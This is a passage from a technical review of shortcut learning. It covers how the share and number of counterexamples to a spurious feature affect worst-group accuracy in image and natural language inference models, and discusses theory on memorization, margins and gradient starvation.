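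All three methods train two classifiers together. One concentrates on images that are easy to classify, which are mostly those where the spurious feature predicts the correct label. The other gives extra weight to images that are hard for the first. None of the methods requires knowing in advance which images are counterexamples. The table shows the best of the three results at each share, which slightly overstates how well any single method performs.

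| Conflicting images | Colored MNIST, ordinary | Colored MNIST, best debiasing | Corrupted CIFAR-10, ordinary | Corrupted CIFAR-10, best debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.9% | 90.9% | 67.6% | 66.8% |
| 10% | 91.2% | 89.1% | 57.1% | 61.3% |
| 5% | 85.5% | 86.1% | 46.9% | 55.8% |
| 2% | 73.3% | 83.8% | 34.9% | 47.3% |
| 1% | 59.4% | 80.0% | 28.2% | 39.4% |
| 0.5% | 43.7% | 71.6% | 22.3% | 32.0% |

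These are average accuracies on test sets where the spurious feature is random, so they are not comparable with worst-group figures. On Colored MNIST, colour matches the digit in about 10% of test images. Even if the network with ordinary training classified all of those correctly at the 0.5% share, it must also have classified at least 37% of the conflicting images correctly to reach 43.7%. The five-class network had a worst-group accuracy of zero at the same share and with about the same number of counterexamples. Both results can be true because a network can fail completely on one combination of digit and colour while doing fairly well on others. They also come from different networks and training schedules. The zero in the five-class table therefore doesn't show that the network learned nothing from 270 counterexamples.

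On Colored MNIST, debiasing helps a lot when the minority group is below 5% of the data, makes almost no difference at 5%, and hurts above 5%. These methods assume that colour is easier to learn than the digit, and Vandenhirtz and colleagues suggest that this is probably no longer true at 10% and 20%. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, debiasing still helps at 10%.

The difficulty of the core feature also affects the shape of the curve. On Colored MNIST, doubling the share of conflicting images from 0.5% to 1% adds 15.7 points, but going from 10% to 20% adds only 3.7. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, where objects are much harder to recognise than digits, the same doublings add 6.0 and 10.5 points. A share that is nearly enough for an easy core feature may therefore be far too small for a hard one. The networks also differ (a simple one for digits and an 18-layer one for photographs), so the images don't account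 for all of the difference.

### Dominoes

Dominoes datasets stack one image above another, so experimenters can choose the difficulty of each feature separately. Kirichenko and colleagues put a handwritten 0 or 1 on top as the spurious feature. The core feature, on the bottom, was a 7 or a 9 in one dataset, a coat or a dress in another, and a car or a truck in the third. The top half was always easy, since even a linear classifier can tell a 0 from a 1. The researchers trained a 20-layer network from random weights for 500 passes through the training data, at correlation strengths of 95%, 99% and 100%.

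At 100% correlation, worst-group accuracy was 0% on all three datasets. The top and bottom halves fit the labels equally well, but the network used only the top. This preference for simple features is known as simplicity bias. The network ignored the bottom half just as completely when using it meant telling a 7 from a 9, which is not hard for a network of this size.

At 99% and 95%, the networks did learn the core feature, and they performed even better when a black rectangle replaced the top half. But black is not a neutral replacement. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0, so a network might treat an empty top half as a 1.

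If the Dominoes training sets included every available image of the chosen classes, each had roughly 8,000 to 10,000 images after the validation split, and 1% of that is 80 to 100 counterexamples, fewer than the 270 that left the five-class network at zero. But Dominoes has only two minority groups, so each had 40 to 50 examples instead of 13 or 14. The network also trained on each example 500 times instead of five. The number of examples per group, or the number of times the network trains on each one, may matter more than the total number of counterexamples.

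### 2,700 digits and 240 birds

At a correlation strength of 95%, the five-class network had 2,700 counterexamples and a worst-group accuracy of 40.8%. The Waterbirds network had 240 counterexamples and a worst-group accuracy of about 74%. The minority fraction was 5% in both cases, and the network with more counterexamples did worse, so neither the fraction nor the number of counterexamples can explain the difference.

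Pretraining probably explains most of the difference. The digit network started from random weights, and a Waterbirds network that also started from random weights scores only 6.9%. Of these two networks, the one with more counterexamples did better.

Without any counterexamples, the pretrained network got 38.4% on the worst Waterbirds group, while the digit network got zero. The first 5% of counterexamples added 35 points on Waterbirds and 41 on Colored MNIST, so the digit network gained slightly more. However, this gain closed 43% of the gap to its score without any correlation, compared with 66% for Waterbirds.

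The minority groups also differ in number, with the 2,700 digits spread over 20 groups of about 135 and the 240 birds over two groups of 184 and 56. The totals differ by a factor of 11, but the smallest groups differ by a factor of only 2.4. The lowest of 20 accuracies also tends to be lower than the lowest of two. If accuracies in the minority groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the worst of 20 groups will be about 19 points below the mean, and the worst of two about 6 points below it.

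The difference in training length brings the minority counts even closer together. Fifty passes over 240 birds amount to 12,000 minority images, counting repeats, and five passes over 2,700 digits amount to 13,500. Training on the digits may have stopped before the network had learned all it could from them.

Finally, colour is unusually easy to learn. A single pixel of the digit reveals it, while telling a lake from a forest requires more of the image. An easier spurious feature should take more counterexamples to overcome, but these experiments differ in too many other ways to measure this effect. Training a pretrained network on the five-class data, or training the original network for 50 passes, would help separate the explanations.

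### More images at the same correlation

In all the curves above, the share and the number of counterexamples change together. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) come closer to separating them. They trained on Colored MNIST sets of different sizes, with a parameter γ fixed at 0.4, and measured accuracy on out-of-distribution test data.

| Training images | ERM | Invariant risk minimization | Greyscale images |
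|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 69.0% | 72.0% | 82.0% |
| 1,000 | 88.5% | 90.0% | – |
| 2,000 | 90.0% | 91.0% | 93.0% |

In these experiments, γ is the difference between training environments in how often colour disagrees with the label, not the minority fraction. With two environments of equal size, disagreement rates of 0% and 40% give γ = 0.4 and an overall minority fraction of 20%, while rates of 30% and 70% give the same γ and a minority fraction of 50%. The minority fraction cannot be below 20% for this γ, so the correlation was weaker than in most of the experiments above. The labels must be cleaner than in the original two-class version, where flipped labels would limit the greyscale network to about 75% accuracy.

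ERM gained 21 points between 500 and 2,000 images, mostly from the first doubling. The greyscale network, which cannot use colour, gained 11 points over the same range, so about half of ERM's improvement probably reflects better digit recognition in general. The rest narrowed the gap between the two networks from 13 points to 3, which suggests that ERM relied less on colour when it had more data. If the flip rates stayed the same, so did the minority fraction, which would mean that the number of examples has an effect of its own. The experiment does not show whether the extra minority images or the extra majority images were responsible.

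Zhou and colleagues also report worst-group accuracy for ERM on Waterbirds at three training set sizes: 62% with 1,000 images, 74% with 5,000 and 79% with at least 10,000. The standard training set has 4,795 images, so the largest set must include images from outside it, possibly with different group proportions.

Their comparisons across values of γ are harder to interpret. With 2,000 images, ERM's worst-group accuracy on Colored MNIST rose from 54% at γ = 0 to 76% at γ = 0.8, and they attribute such gains to more varied environments. But if two equal-sized environments have minority fractions that differ by 80 percentage points, the overall minority fraction must be between 40% and 60%. The correlation in the combined data then nearly disappears, and that alone would improve ERM's accuracy.

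Larger datasets may not help when labels are wrong. In a simulation with linear classifiers, Sanyal and colleagues found that more training data always raised accuracy on data like the training set, but lowered it on shifted data if some labels were noisy. At a fixed noise rate, a larger dataset contains more wrong labels, and the classifiers memorized these by relying on more of the irrelevant features.

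## A two-feature model of why the minority fraction matters

The image experiments showed how accuracy falls as minority examples become rarer, but not why. To look for an explanation, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) used artificial data with only two kinds of feature and controlled how informative each one was. They concluded that a large model can fit its training data in more than one way, and that the easiest may be to use the spurious feature and memorize the exceptions.

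### Two dials

Each artificial example has a label y and a spurious attribute a, both either +1 or −1. The classifier receives neither of them directly. Its input is 100 core numbers and 100 spurious numbers, which come from normal distributions:

each core number ~ N(y, σ_core²)

each spurious number ~ N(a, σ_spu²)

Here N(y, σ²) stands for a normal distribution with mean y and variance σ². One dial is the majority fraction, 1 − m. The other is the spurious-core information ratio:

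r = σ_core² / σ_spu²

When r is high, the spurious numbers reveal a more clearly than the core numbers reveal y.

The standard version has 3,000 training examples, a 90% majority, a core variance of 100 and a spurious variance of 1, so r is 100. Averaging 100 numbers divides their variance by 100, so the core average has a standard deviation of 1 around y, and the spurious average has a standard deviation of 0.1 around a. The core average therefore has the wrong sign in about 16% of examples, which is the lowest error rate any classifier can reach using only the core numbers. The spurious average almost always has the same sign as a.

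Sagawa and colleagues passed the 200 numbers through a layer of fixed random weights and trained a linear classifier on the outputs, using more outputs to make larger models. They weighted the loss so that every group counted equally. The lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, came from a model too small to fit all the training data. Very large models fitted every training example and had a lower average error, but their worst-group error levelled off at about 55%.

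Both the majority fraction and r affected this result. With a 50% majority, the large models had a lower worst-group error than any of the small ones. With a 90% majority, large models did worse than small ones only when r was at least about 1. Increasing model size also stopped raising worst-group error when the researchers replaced the spurious feature with noise centred on zero, which confirms that the feature was responsible. On Waterbirds and CelebA, they again found that larger models had higher worst-group error.

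The 28.5% depends on the weighted loss. With ERM, the method used for the dose-response curves on images, worst-group error in the simulation was above 48% at every model size, although average error fell as low as 9.0%. A small ERM model can't memorize much, but it still does badly on the minority because the minority gets only a tenth of the weight in its loss. The memorization account applies to models large enough to fit all the training data.

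### The cost of memorizing

Once a model can classify every training example correctly, training error no longer separates one solution from another. The choice then depends on the training method. For linear classifiers trained with the logistic loss, gradient descent (the usual procedure of repeated small adjustments that lower the loss) gradually approaches a particular solution, the one with the smallest weights w that satisfy

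yᵢ × (w · xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i

The left-hand side is the example's margin, which is positive when the classifier is right and grows with its confidence. The size of the weights is their norm, ‖w‖, the square root of the sum of their squares. Researchers call this solution the max-margin classifier.

To analyze memorization, Sagawa and colleagues simplified the data to one core number, one spurious number and N noise numbers per example. If N is large, the noise in any two examples is almost unrelated. The classifier can then correct its prediction on one training example by adding weight in the direction of that example's noise, with hardly any effect on its other predictions. Each such correction increases the norm of the weights, so favoring small weights also favors memorizing few examples.

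A classifier that uses only the spurious number fits the majority easily and has to memorize the minority. Sagawa and colleagues proved that some classifier of this kind satisfies

‖w‖² ≤ γ₁² + γ₂ × n_min / σ_noise²

where n_min is the number of minority examples, σ_noise² is the total variance of an example's noise numbers, and the γs are constants. A classifier that uses only the core number treats all groups alike, but it has to memorize the examples in which noise has pushed the core number too far the wrong way. These make up a fixed share of all n examples, so every such classifier satisfies

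‖w‖² ≥ γ₃ × n / σ_noise²

The norm of the spurious solution grows with the number of minority examples, while the norm of the solution that uses the core feature grows with the size of the whole dataset. When minority examples are rare enough, the spurious solution has the smaller norm. Doubling the dataset at the same proportions increases both norms by about the same factor, so in this account the minority fraction matters much more than the number of minority examples. The improvement that Zhou and colleagues measured on larger Colored MNIST training sets would need another explanation.

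Theorem 1 in the 2020 paper extends the comparison to classifiers that mix the two features. It assumes a minority fraction of at most 1 in 2,001, at least 100 minority examples, a core variance of at least 1, and sufficiently small spurious and noise variances. Given enough noise numbers, the max-margin classifier then has, with high probability,

worst-group error ≥ 2/3

In the limit of unlimited data, a classifier trained on the weighted loss has a worst-group error below 1/4 at the same minority fraction, provided there are no noise numbers it can use to memorize examples, the core variance is 1 and the spurious feature is perfectly clear. The 2/3 figure applies to both weighted and unweighted training, because both lead to the same max-margin classifier once the model can fit all the training data.

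### A break-even count

To illustrate the trade-off with a simpler calculation, suppose there are 1,000 training examples, the spurious number always equals a, and the core number is y plus noise with standard deviation σ. The core number has the wrong sign with probability Φ(−1/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Core noise σ | Share of examples the core feature misjudges | Examples to memorize when using the core feature |
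|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 159 |
| 0.75 | 9.1% | 91 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 23 |
| 0.33 | 0.1% | 1 |

A model that uses the spurious feature must memorize the whole minority. With core noise of 1, this requires less memorization than using the core feature as long as the minority has fewer than about 160 examples. With core noise of 0.5, that threshold falls to about 23. A minority of 50 would therefore favour the spurious feature in the first case and the core feature in the second.

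This counting argument is not the theorem. It assumes that every memorized example takes the same amount of weight to correct, although an example far on the wrong side takes more than one only slightly on the wrong side. Adding up squared norms instead moves the break-even points to roughly 130 and 20, assuming unrelated noise and a negligible contribution from the weights on the two features. Both versions also assume that the classifier picks one feature, whereas a max-margin classifier can use some of each.

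Even so, the count fits the simulation fairly well. Core noise there is equivalent to 1, so using the core feature means memorizing about 476 of the 3,000 examples. Using the spurious feature means memorizing the minority, which has 300 examples at a 90% majority and 1,500 at a 50% majority. The feature that requires less memorization therefore changes from spurious to core, as it did in the experiment. At a 90% majority, the switch between features should occur at an information ratio of about 2 according to the count, not far from the value of about 1 at which size began to do harm.

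The count is also the number of training errors each feature would make by itself. When the minority fraction is below the break-even point, the spurious feature is the better single predictor on the training data, as colour is in the two-class version of Colored MNIST. Relying on it may even improve a model's accuracy on new data from the same distribution. For linear regression, *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves there can be a trade-off between low reliance on a spurious feature and low test loss.

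### From the theorem to real networks

None of the image benchmarks comes close to meeting the conditions of Theorem 1. The theorem requires at least 100 minority examples, making up at most 1 in 2,001 of the training set, so the training set must contain at least 200,100 examples. The minority fraction in Waterbirds is about 100 times too large. The constants in such proofs are often much stricter than the effect requires, and the effect was clear in the simulation at a minority fraction of 10%, but the theorem does not cover that case.

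The theorem's assumption about core noise is a bigger problem, because it requires a core feature that indicates the wrong label for at least 16% of examples. Bird shapes and handwritten digits are much clearer than that, at least to a trained network. When colour was uninformative, the five-class Colored MNIST network classified 94.5% of its worst group correctly, which would put the break-even at a minority fraction of about 5% or less. But at 5%, its worst-group accuracy was only 40.8%. The comparison is loose, since this network trained for only five passes and may not have fitted all its data. Sagawa and colleagues note that a model might favour the spurious feature because the core feature is more complex rather than noisier.

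You, Dai and colleagues (2025) give more direct evidence of memorization in *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*. They trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds with ERM, then zeroed a few of its neurons (here, channels of a convolutional layer), choosing those whose weights had the largest gradients for a group or the largest magnitudes.

| Group | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
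|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land (majority) | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| Waterbirds on water (majority) | 97.6% | 96.3% |
| Landbirds on water (minority) | 47.8% | 35.7% |
| Waterbirds on land (minority) | 69.6% | 57.0% |

Removing up to three neurons changed training accuracy by as much as 12.0 points in a minority group, but by no more than 2.2 points in a majority group. The 12-point change corresponds to 22 of the 184 landbirds on water. Replacing the neurons' weights with small random values had a similar effect.

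You and colleagues report that minority accuracy stayed relatively stable in testing while training accuracy dropped, which supports their view that these neurons store information about particular training images. If minority images were simply closer to the decision boundary, so that any damage to the network affected them more, their test accuracy should have changed just as much. But the network misclassified more than half of the landbirds on water in its own training set, so it differs from the model in the theorem, which fits all of its training data. Memorization can account for the gap of 12 to 13 points between training and test accuracy in the minority groups, but not for the images the network never learned to classify.

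### Failure with a perfect core feature

If models use the spurious feature only because the core feature is noisy, a model with a noiseless core feature should not use the spurious one. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) studies tasks in which the core feature always determines the label. In the simplest of these, both features are single numbers, and the four groups form the corners of a rectangle. The max-margin classifier does not use the spurious feature in this task, however strongly that feature correlates with the label.

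Handwritten digits behave differently. Nagarajan and colleagues found that a linear classifier needs a larger norm to fit more digits, perhaps because a larger sample includes more difficult ones. Let ‖w_all‖ be the norm needed to fit every example from core features, and ‖w_min‖ the norm needed for the minority alone. A classifier can save weight by using the spurious feature for the majority and the core features for the minority. With q = ‖w_min‖ / ‖w_all‖ and a spurious feature of ±1, the weight on that feature satisfies

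1 − 2√q ≤ w_spurious ≤ 1/q − 1

If q is 0.04, the weight on the spurious feature is at least 0.6. Flipping that feature then lowers the margin by at least 1.2, enough to turn a correct prediction with a margin of 1 into an error. If q is 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11. Fewer minority examples mean a smaller q, so this account also predicts more reliance on the spurious feature at lower minority fractions, even without noise in the labels or the core feature.

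The scale of the features can have the same effect. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples. Each example had a core number equal to the label, a spurious number of ±10, and 298 noise numbers. The spurious number matched the label in 90% of examples. The break-even count favours the core feature, because using it leaves no examples to memorize, while using the spurious feature leaves about 100. The classifier still relied on the spurious feature. It fitted all the training data, but on new examples it got about 90% right where the spurious feature matched the label and about 30% right where it did not.

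A weight of 0.1 on the spurious number gives a margin of 1, while the core number needs a weight of 1 for the same margin. The classifier can therefore fit the majority with less weight and use some of the difference to memorize the minority. Puli and colleagues proved that this happens when the minority is less than a tenth of the data, there are enough noise numbers and the spurious number is large enough. It does not require overparameterization (having more weights than training examples), since the classifier had only 300 weights for 1,000 examples.

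Puli and colleagues also proved that a linear classifier with fewer weights than examples uses only the core feature if every example must have the same margin. In their image and text experiments, training losses that discourage very large margins reduced reliance on spurious features, which suggests that the preference for large margins is part of the problem. It is harder to say how much this preference matters in practice, because they set the factor of 10 by hand, and there is no simple way to measure the equivalent number for a lake behind a gull in a photograph.

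### Which feature the model learns first

The accounts based on norms describe where training ends up, but real training stops earlier. Nagarajan and colleagues show that this matters even for the four-cornered data, where the max-margin classifier ignores the spurious feature. At the start of training, every example has about the same influence on the weights. With a spurious feature of ±B, the first update to its weight is proportional to

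(1 − m) × B − m × B = (1 − 2m) × B

which is the correlation coefficient times the size of the feature. Later updates can undo this, but they shrink as the loss falls. After training time t, the spurious feature's contribution relative to the core feature's is at most of the order of

ln((1 − m)/m) / ln t

The fraction inside the first logarithm is the imbalance ratio. The numerator is 0 for balanced data, 2.9 at a minority fraction of 5% and 4.6 at 1%. The denominator grows slowly, so halving the bound requires squaring the training time, for example from 1,000 steps to a million.

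To test this on neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of a set of images, one with a spurious feature that matched the labels and one with a feature that contradicted them. They then duplicated the matching images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. This cut the minority fraction from 50% to 9% without changing the set of distinct images. Networks trained on the unbalanced set relied more on the spurious feature, both for digits and for photographs of objects. This is unusually clear evidence that the minority's share has an effect separate from its number. The effect can't come from the difficulty of memorizing the minority images either, since duplicating images doesn't change the max-margin classifier.

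Learning one feature first can also leave little gradient for learning others. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this "gradient starvation", in a setting where frequent features slowed the learning of rarer ones. With the logistic loss, an example's influence on the weights is proportional to 1/(1 + e^margin), which falls from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to about 0.05 at a margin of 3. Once the background gives a majority image a large margin, the image contributes little to learning about the bird.

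*Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves a version of this for two coupled features in a simplified network, where strengthening the stronger feature reduces the final response to the weaker one. The paper proposes penalizing large logits instead of large weights. On CelebA, this raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. The size of the gain suggests that overconfidence in easy features is an obstacle, though the CelebA version had four settings, two for each class, which left considerable room for tuning.

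Starvation affects majority and minority examples differently because the spurious feature predicts the wrong label for minority examples, which keeps their loss high. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, for another simplified model, that early in training the average loss is below ln 2 (the loss of a 50/50 prediction) on majority examples and above it on minority examples. Minority examples therefore keep influencing the weights, but only in proportion to their share of the training data.

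### Learning without memorization

LaBonte and Muthukumar ruled out memorization by training on fresh examples at every step. In their model, the core feature depends on whether two inputs have the same sign, so neither input is informative alone. A third input is the spurious feature. They proved that a two-layer network learns the spurious feature first and exponentially fast. If the minority fraction shrinks quickly enough as the number of inputs grows, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority. This happens even when the network trains long enough that it would have learned the core feature if there were no spurious one.

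At larger, constant minority fractions, the network in their simulations eventually learned the core feature too. It did so with a separate set of neurons and kept the spurious feature. They have no full proof for this case, but they analyse a simplified model with a single neuron. Reliance on the spurious feature grows until the influence of the many majority examples, each now small, equals that of the few minority examples. This happens at a margin of

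γ* = ln((1 − m)/m)

Both groups still favour the core feature, which grows at the rate

R = 2m(1 − m) × γ*

The core feature overtakes the spurious one after a time of about ln(√γ*/s)/R, where s is the initial strength of the core feature. The times below assume s = 0.01.

| Minority fraction | Growth rate R of the core feature | Time until it overtakes the spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.40 | 13 |
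| 5% | 0.28 | 18 |
| 1% | 0.091 | 59 |
| 0.5% | 0.053 | 103 |
| 0.1% | 0.014 | 404 |

The units are arbitrary, and times for a single idealized neuron are a poor guide to those for a real network, but the pattern is still informative. Reducing the minority fraction from 10% to 5% increases the time by less than half, but below 1% the time becomes almost inversely proportional to the fraction. If all networks trained for the same time, those with few minority examples might stop before the core feature had caught up, which would produce a steep dose-response curve near zero. This could be what happened to the five-class Colored MNIST network, which trained for five passes and scored zero at 0.5%.

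Training that network for longer would be an obvious test, but with a fixed dataset the result might be hard to interpret, because longer training also gives the network time to memorize the 270 counterexamples. Once memorized, they no longer push it towards the core feature. New counterexamples, like those in newly generated game levels, would continue to push it that way.

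## Natural language inference: adding counterexamples to the word-overlap rule

Researchers can easily add counterexamples to a text training set, because a program can generate thousands of sentences from a template. They have done this for natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis (implies that it is true), contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me".

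MultiNLI (MNLI) is a standard natural language inference dataset with 392,702 training pairs. Crowd workers wrote its hypotheses, often by making a small change to the premise. When every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, the correct label is usually "entailment", so a model can learn to predict the label from shared words instead of comparing meanings.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, described three versions of this shortcut, which they call heuristics.

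| Heuristic | Assumption | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | A premise entails any complete phrase or clause within it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

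Each heuristic is a special case of the one above it. To test for them, McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). For each heuristic, they chose five sentence structures on which it gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each structure, 30,000 in total. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment. A model that follows the heuristics gets 100% on the entailed pairs, 0% on the non-entailed pairs and 50% overall. Accuracy on the non-entailed pairs therefore corresponds to worst-group accuracy.

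### Exceptions in the training data

McCoy and colleagues counted the MNLI training pairs that support and contradict each heuristic. The percentages below follow from their counts.

| Heuristic | Supporting pairs | Contradicting pairs | Minority fraction among these pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 10.8% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 5.3% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 5.5% |

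The minority fraction depends on which pairs are in the denominator. The word-overlap rule fails on 10.8% of the pairs with complete word overlap, about twice the minority fraction in Waterbirds. But most MNLI pairs do not have complete overlap, so these 261 counterexamples make up only 0.07% of the training set, which is also their weight in the average loss. In Waterbirds the two fractions are the same because every image has a background.

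Some of the 261 counterexamples are also weak evidence against the heuristic. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could fit these by treating negation as an exception and still use word overlap everywhere else.

### Adding 30,000 examples

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI. Decomposable Attention ignores word order, ESIM processes each sentence as a sequence, and SPINN uses a parse tree. The fourth, BERT, is a language model pretrained on a large body of text, which they then fine-tuned (trained further) on MNLI. They also retrained each model with 30,000 extra examples, about 8% of the size of MNLI. These examples had the same thirty structures as HANS, but none of the examples appeared in HANS.

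| Model | MNLI accuracy | Lexical overlap, non-entailed | Subsequence, non-entailed | Constituent, non-entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72% | 1% → 26% | 2% → 74% | 3% → 100% |
| ESIM | 77% | 1% → 100% | 2% → 100% | 1% → 100% |
| SPINN | 67% | 2% → 90% | 6% → 100% | 11% → 100% |
| BERT | 84% | 16% → 100% | 4% → 100% | 16% → 100% |

Before the counterexamples were added, every model scored far below the 50% expected from guessing. People can do well on HANS, since three linguists averaged 97% on a sample of it. Crowd workers averaged only 76%, but they did about equally well on entailed and non-entailed pairs, so the heuristics probably did not cause their mistakes.

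The low scores come mostly from the training data. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object ("The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor"), although earlier tests had shown that it can tell subjects from objects. This resembles the Waterbirds result, where networks could recognise the birds but gave more weight to the background.

About half of the added examples were counterexamples. They raised the share of counterexamples from 0.07% to 3.6% of the training set, and from 10.8% to 47% of the pairs with complete overlap. BERT's accuracy on MNLI hardly changed (84.1% to 84.4%). Decomposable Attention's accuracy fell from 72.4% to 66.0% on MNLI and reached only 26% on the lexical overlap pairs. This model cannot represent word order, so it cannot distinguish "the doctor paid the actor" from "the actor paid the doctor", however many counterexamples it is trained on.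 The counterexamples may therefore affect it in the same way as wrong labels.

### The rule or the template

BERT may have scored 100% on familiar structures by learning thirty templates and the label for each, while still using word overlap on other sentences. To test this, McCoy and colleagues ran five more experiments per model, each time leaving six of the thirty structures out of the added examples and testing on those six. A model that had only memorized templates would do no better on the missing structures than it did without any added examples.

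BERT improved on many of the structures left out of the added examples. Its average accuracy across the fifteen non-entailed structures was 12% after training on MNLI alone, 56% when the added examples left out the structure being tested, and 100% when they included it. By this calculation, about half of the gain carried over to new structures.

BERT's average accuracy on entailed structures fell from 98% to 73% when those structures were missing, so part of its improvement came from answering "non-entailment" more often. Average accuracy on all missing structures, entailed and non-entailed, rose only from 55% to 64%.

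| Structure missing from the added examples | Non-entailed pairs, before → after | Entailed pairs, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase, such as "the judge behind the manager" | 25% → 97% | 100% → 100% |
| Relative clause, such as "the actors that danced" | 18% → 84% | 99% → 100% |
| Opening adverb, such as "probably" or "certainly" | 8% → 84% | 100% → 96% |
| Opening clause, such as "unless…" or "because…" | 50% → 100% | 100% → 3% |
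| Passive, such as "the senators were helped by the managers" | 0% → 0% | 100% → 0% |

In the top three rows, BERT got both kinds of pair right without having seen the structure among the added examples, which is good evidence that it learned something general. With opening clauses, it accepted all of the entailed pairs and half of the non-entailed ones before training on the added examples, and rejected nearly all of both afterwards. The passives are the clearest case of memorization, with BERT replacing one shortcut with another. When McCoy and colleagues left out the non-entailed passives, the added examples still included entailed ones, and BERT labeled all the test passives entailed. When they left out the entailed passives instead, it labeled them all non-entailed.

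McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on an older dataset of comparisons, such as whether one animal is nastier than another. Its vocabulary differs from that of HANS, which contains no comparatives. Training with the 30,000 examples raised accuracy on non-entailed pairs from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. McCoy and colleagues suggest the difference arose because most HANS sentences are short.

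Zhou and Tan (2021), in *Investigating the Effect of Natural Language Explanations on Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, tested unfamiliar structures separately from unfamiliar words. They divided 118 detailed HANS templates into five parts, trained on four of them with 1 to 16 examples per template, and tested on all four combinations of old and new templates with old and new words. Prior training on another inference dataset improved accuracy on new templates and words, whereas having the model write an explanation before answering made the model less accurate. High accuracy on old templates with new words would show that the model had not just memorized sentences, but testing for the rule itself requires new templates.

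### Smaller additions

McCoy and colleagues left open how many counterexamples a model needs. In *Using Focal Loss to Fight Shallow Heuristics*, Rajič, Stresec and colleagues (2022) added 0, 100 or 1,000 randomly chosen HANS training examples to MNLI and fine-tuned BERT five times on each mixture. The accuracies below are averages over the three heuristics. The fractions assume that half of the added examples were counterexamples.

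| HANS examples added | Counterexamples added | Minority fraction among pairs with complete overlap | Accuracy, non-entailed | Accuracy, entailed | Accuracy, all of HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10.8% | 4.8% | 99.6% | 52.2% |
| 100 | about 50 | 12.3% | 26.3% | 95.2% | 60.8% |
| 1,000 | about 500 | 22.3% | 94.4% | 94.1% | 94.2% |

The first 100 examples raised accuracy on non-entailed pairs by about 22 points, and the next 900 raised it by another 68. Most of the 30,000 examples in the original experiment were therefore unnecessary for a high score on HANS. The 1,000 examples equaled 0.25% of the size of MNLI, and accuracy on MNLI stayed close to 84% for all three amounts.

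BERT scored 4.8% after training on MNLI, which already contains 261 counterexamples, and adding 50 more raised its score to 26.3%. The new ones came from the same templates as the test, while those in MNLI were more varied and often had another explanation, so similarity to the test matters as well as number. Rajič and colleagues did not hold out any structures, so their curve may partly reflect how quickly BERT learns templates. BERT does learn them from few examples, since even the largest addition had only about 33 counterexamples for each non-entailed structure. By contrast, the five-class Colored MNIST network, which had no pretraining, reached only 41% with 135 per minority group.

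Rajič and colleagues also tested whether a different loss could replace the missing counterexamples. If p is the probability that the model gives the correct label, the usual loss is −log p. Focal loss is

focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ × log p

The extra factor shrinks the loss on examples that the model already classifies confidently. When γ is 5 and p is 0.9, the loss falls to one hundred-thousandth of its usual value. With no HANS examples added, γ = 5 raised overall accuracy on HANS from 52.2% to 59.5%. With 1,000 added, it lowered accuracy from 94.2% to 67.6%. Focal loss emphasises every hard example, including ambiguous or mislabelled ones, so it may have diluted the influence of the counterexamples once there were enough of them to learn from.

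A few counterexamples can also help diagnose why a model fails. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019) proposes training an already trained model further on a small part of a challenge dataset, then testing it on both the challenge data and the original data. If the model now does well on both, the original training data probably lacked variety. If it still fails the challenge, the model itself has a weakness. If it gets worse on the original data, the two datasets conflict in some way, for instance in how often each label occurs.

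BERT's results on HANS fit the diagnosis of too little variety in the training data, although Rajič and colleagues mixed the new examples into MNLI instead of adding a separate stage of training. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) used a separate stage, with 100, 200 or 300 examples, for a task in which the premises are tables. Accuracy rose on the altered examples but fell on the original tests. Mixing the examples into the full training set may avoid this loss, because the model keeps training on the original data.

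Counterexamples can also be made by altering the syntax of existing sentences instead of using templates. *Generalization in NLI* (Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers, 2021) reports that Min and colleagues (2020) improved results on HANS by adding MNLI sentences altered in this way. Min and colleagues suggest that BERT learns about syntax in pretraining but has no strong tendency to use it for inference, and that the added sentences nudge it to do so.

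### One hundred runs of the same model

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the random starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples.

| Test | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI development set | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% | under 1 point |
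| Lexical overlap, non-entailed | 5% | 55% | 28% | 12 points |
| Subsequence, non-entailed | 1% | 14% | 5% | 2 points |
| Constituent, non-entailed | 3% | 24% | 13% | 4 points |
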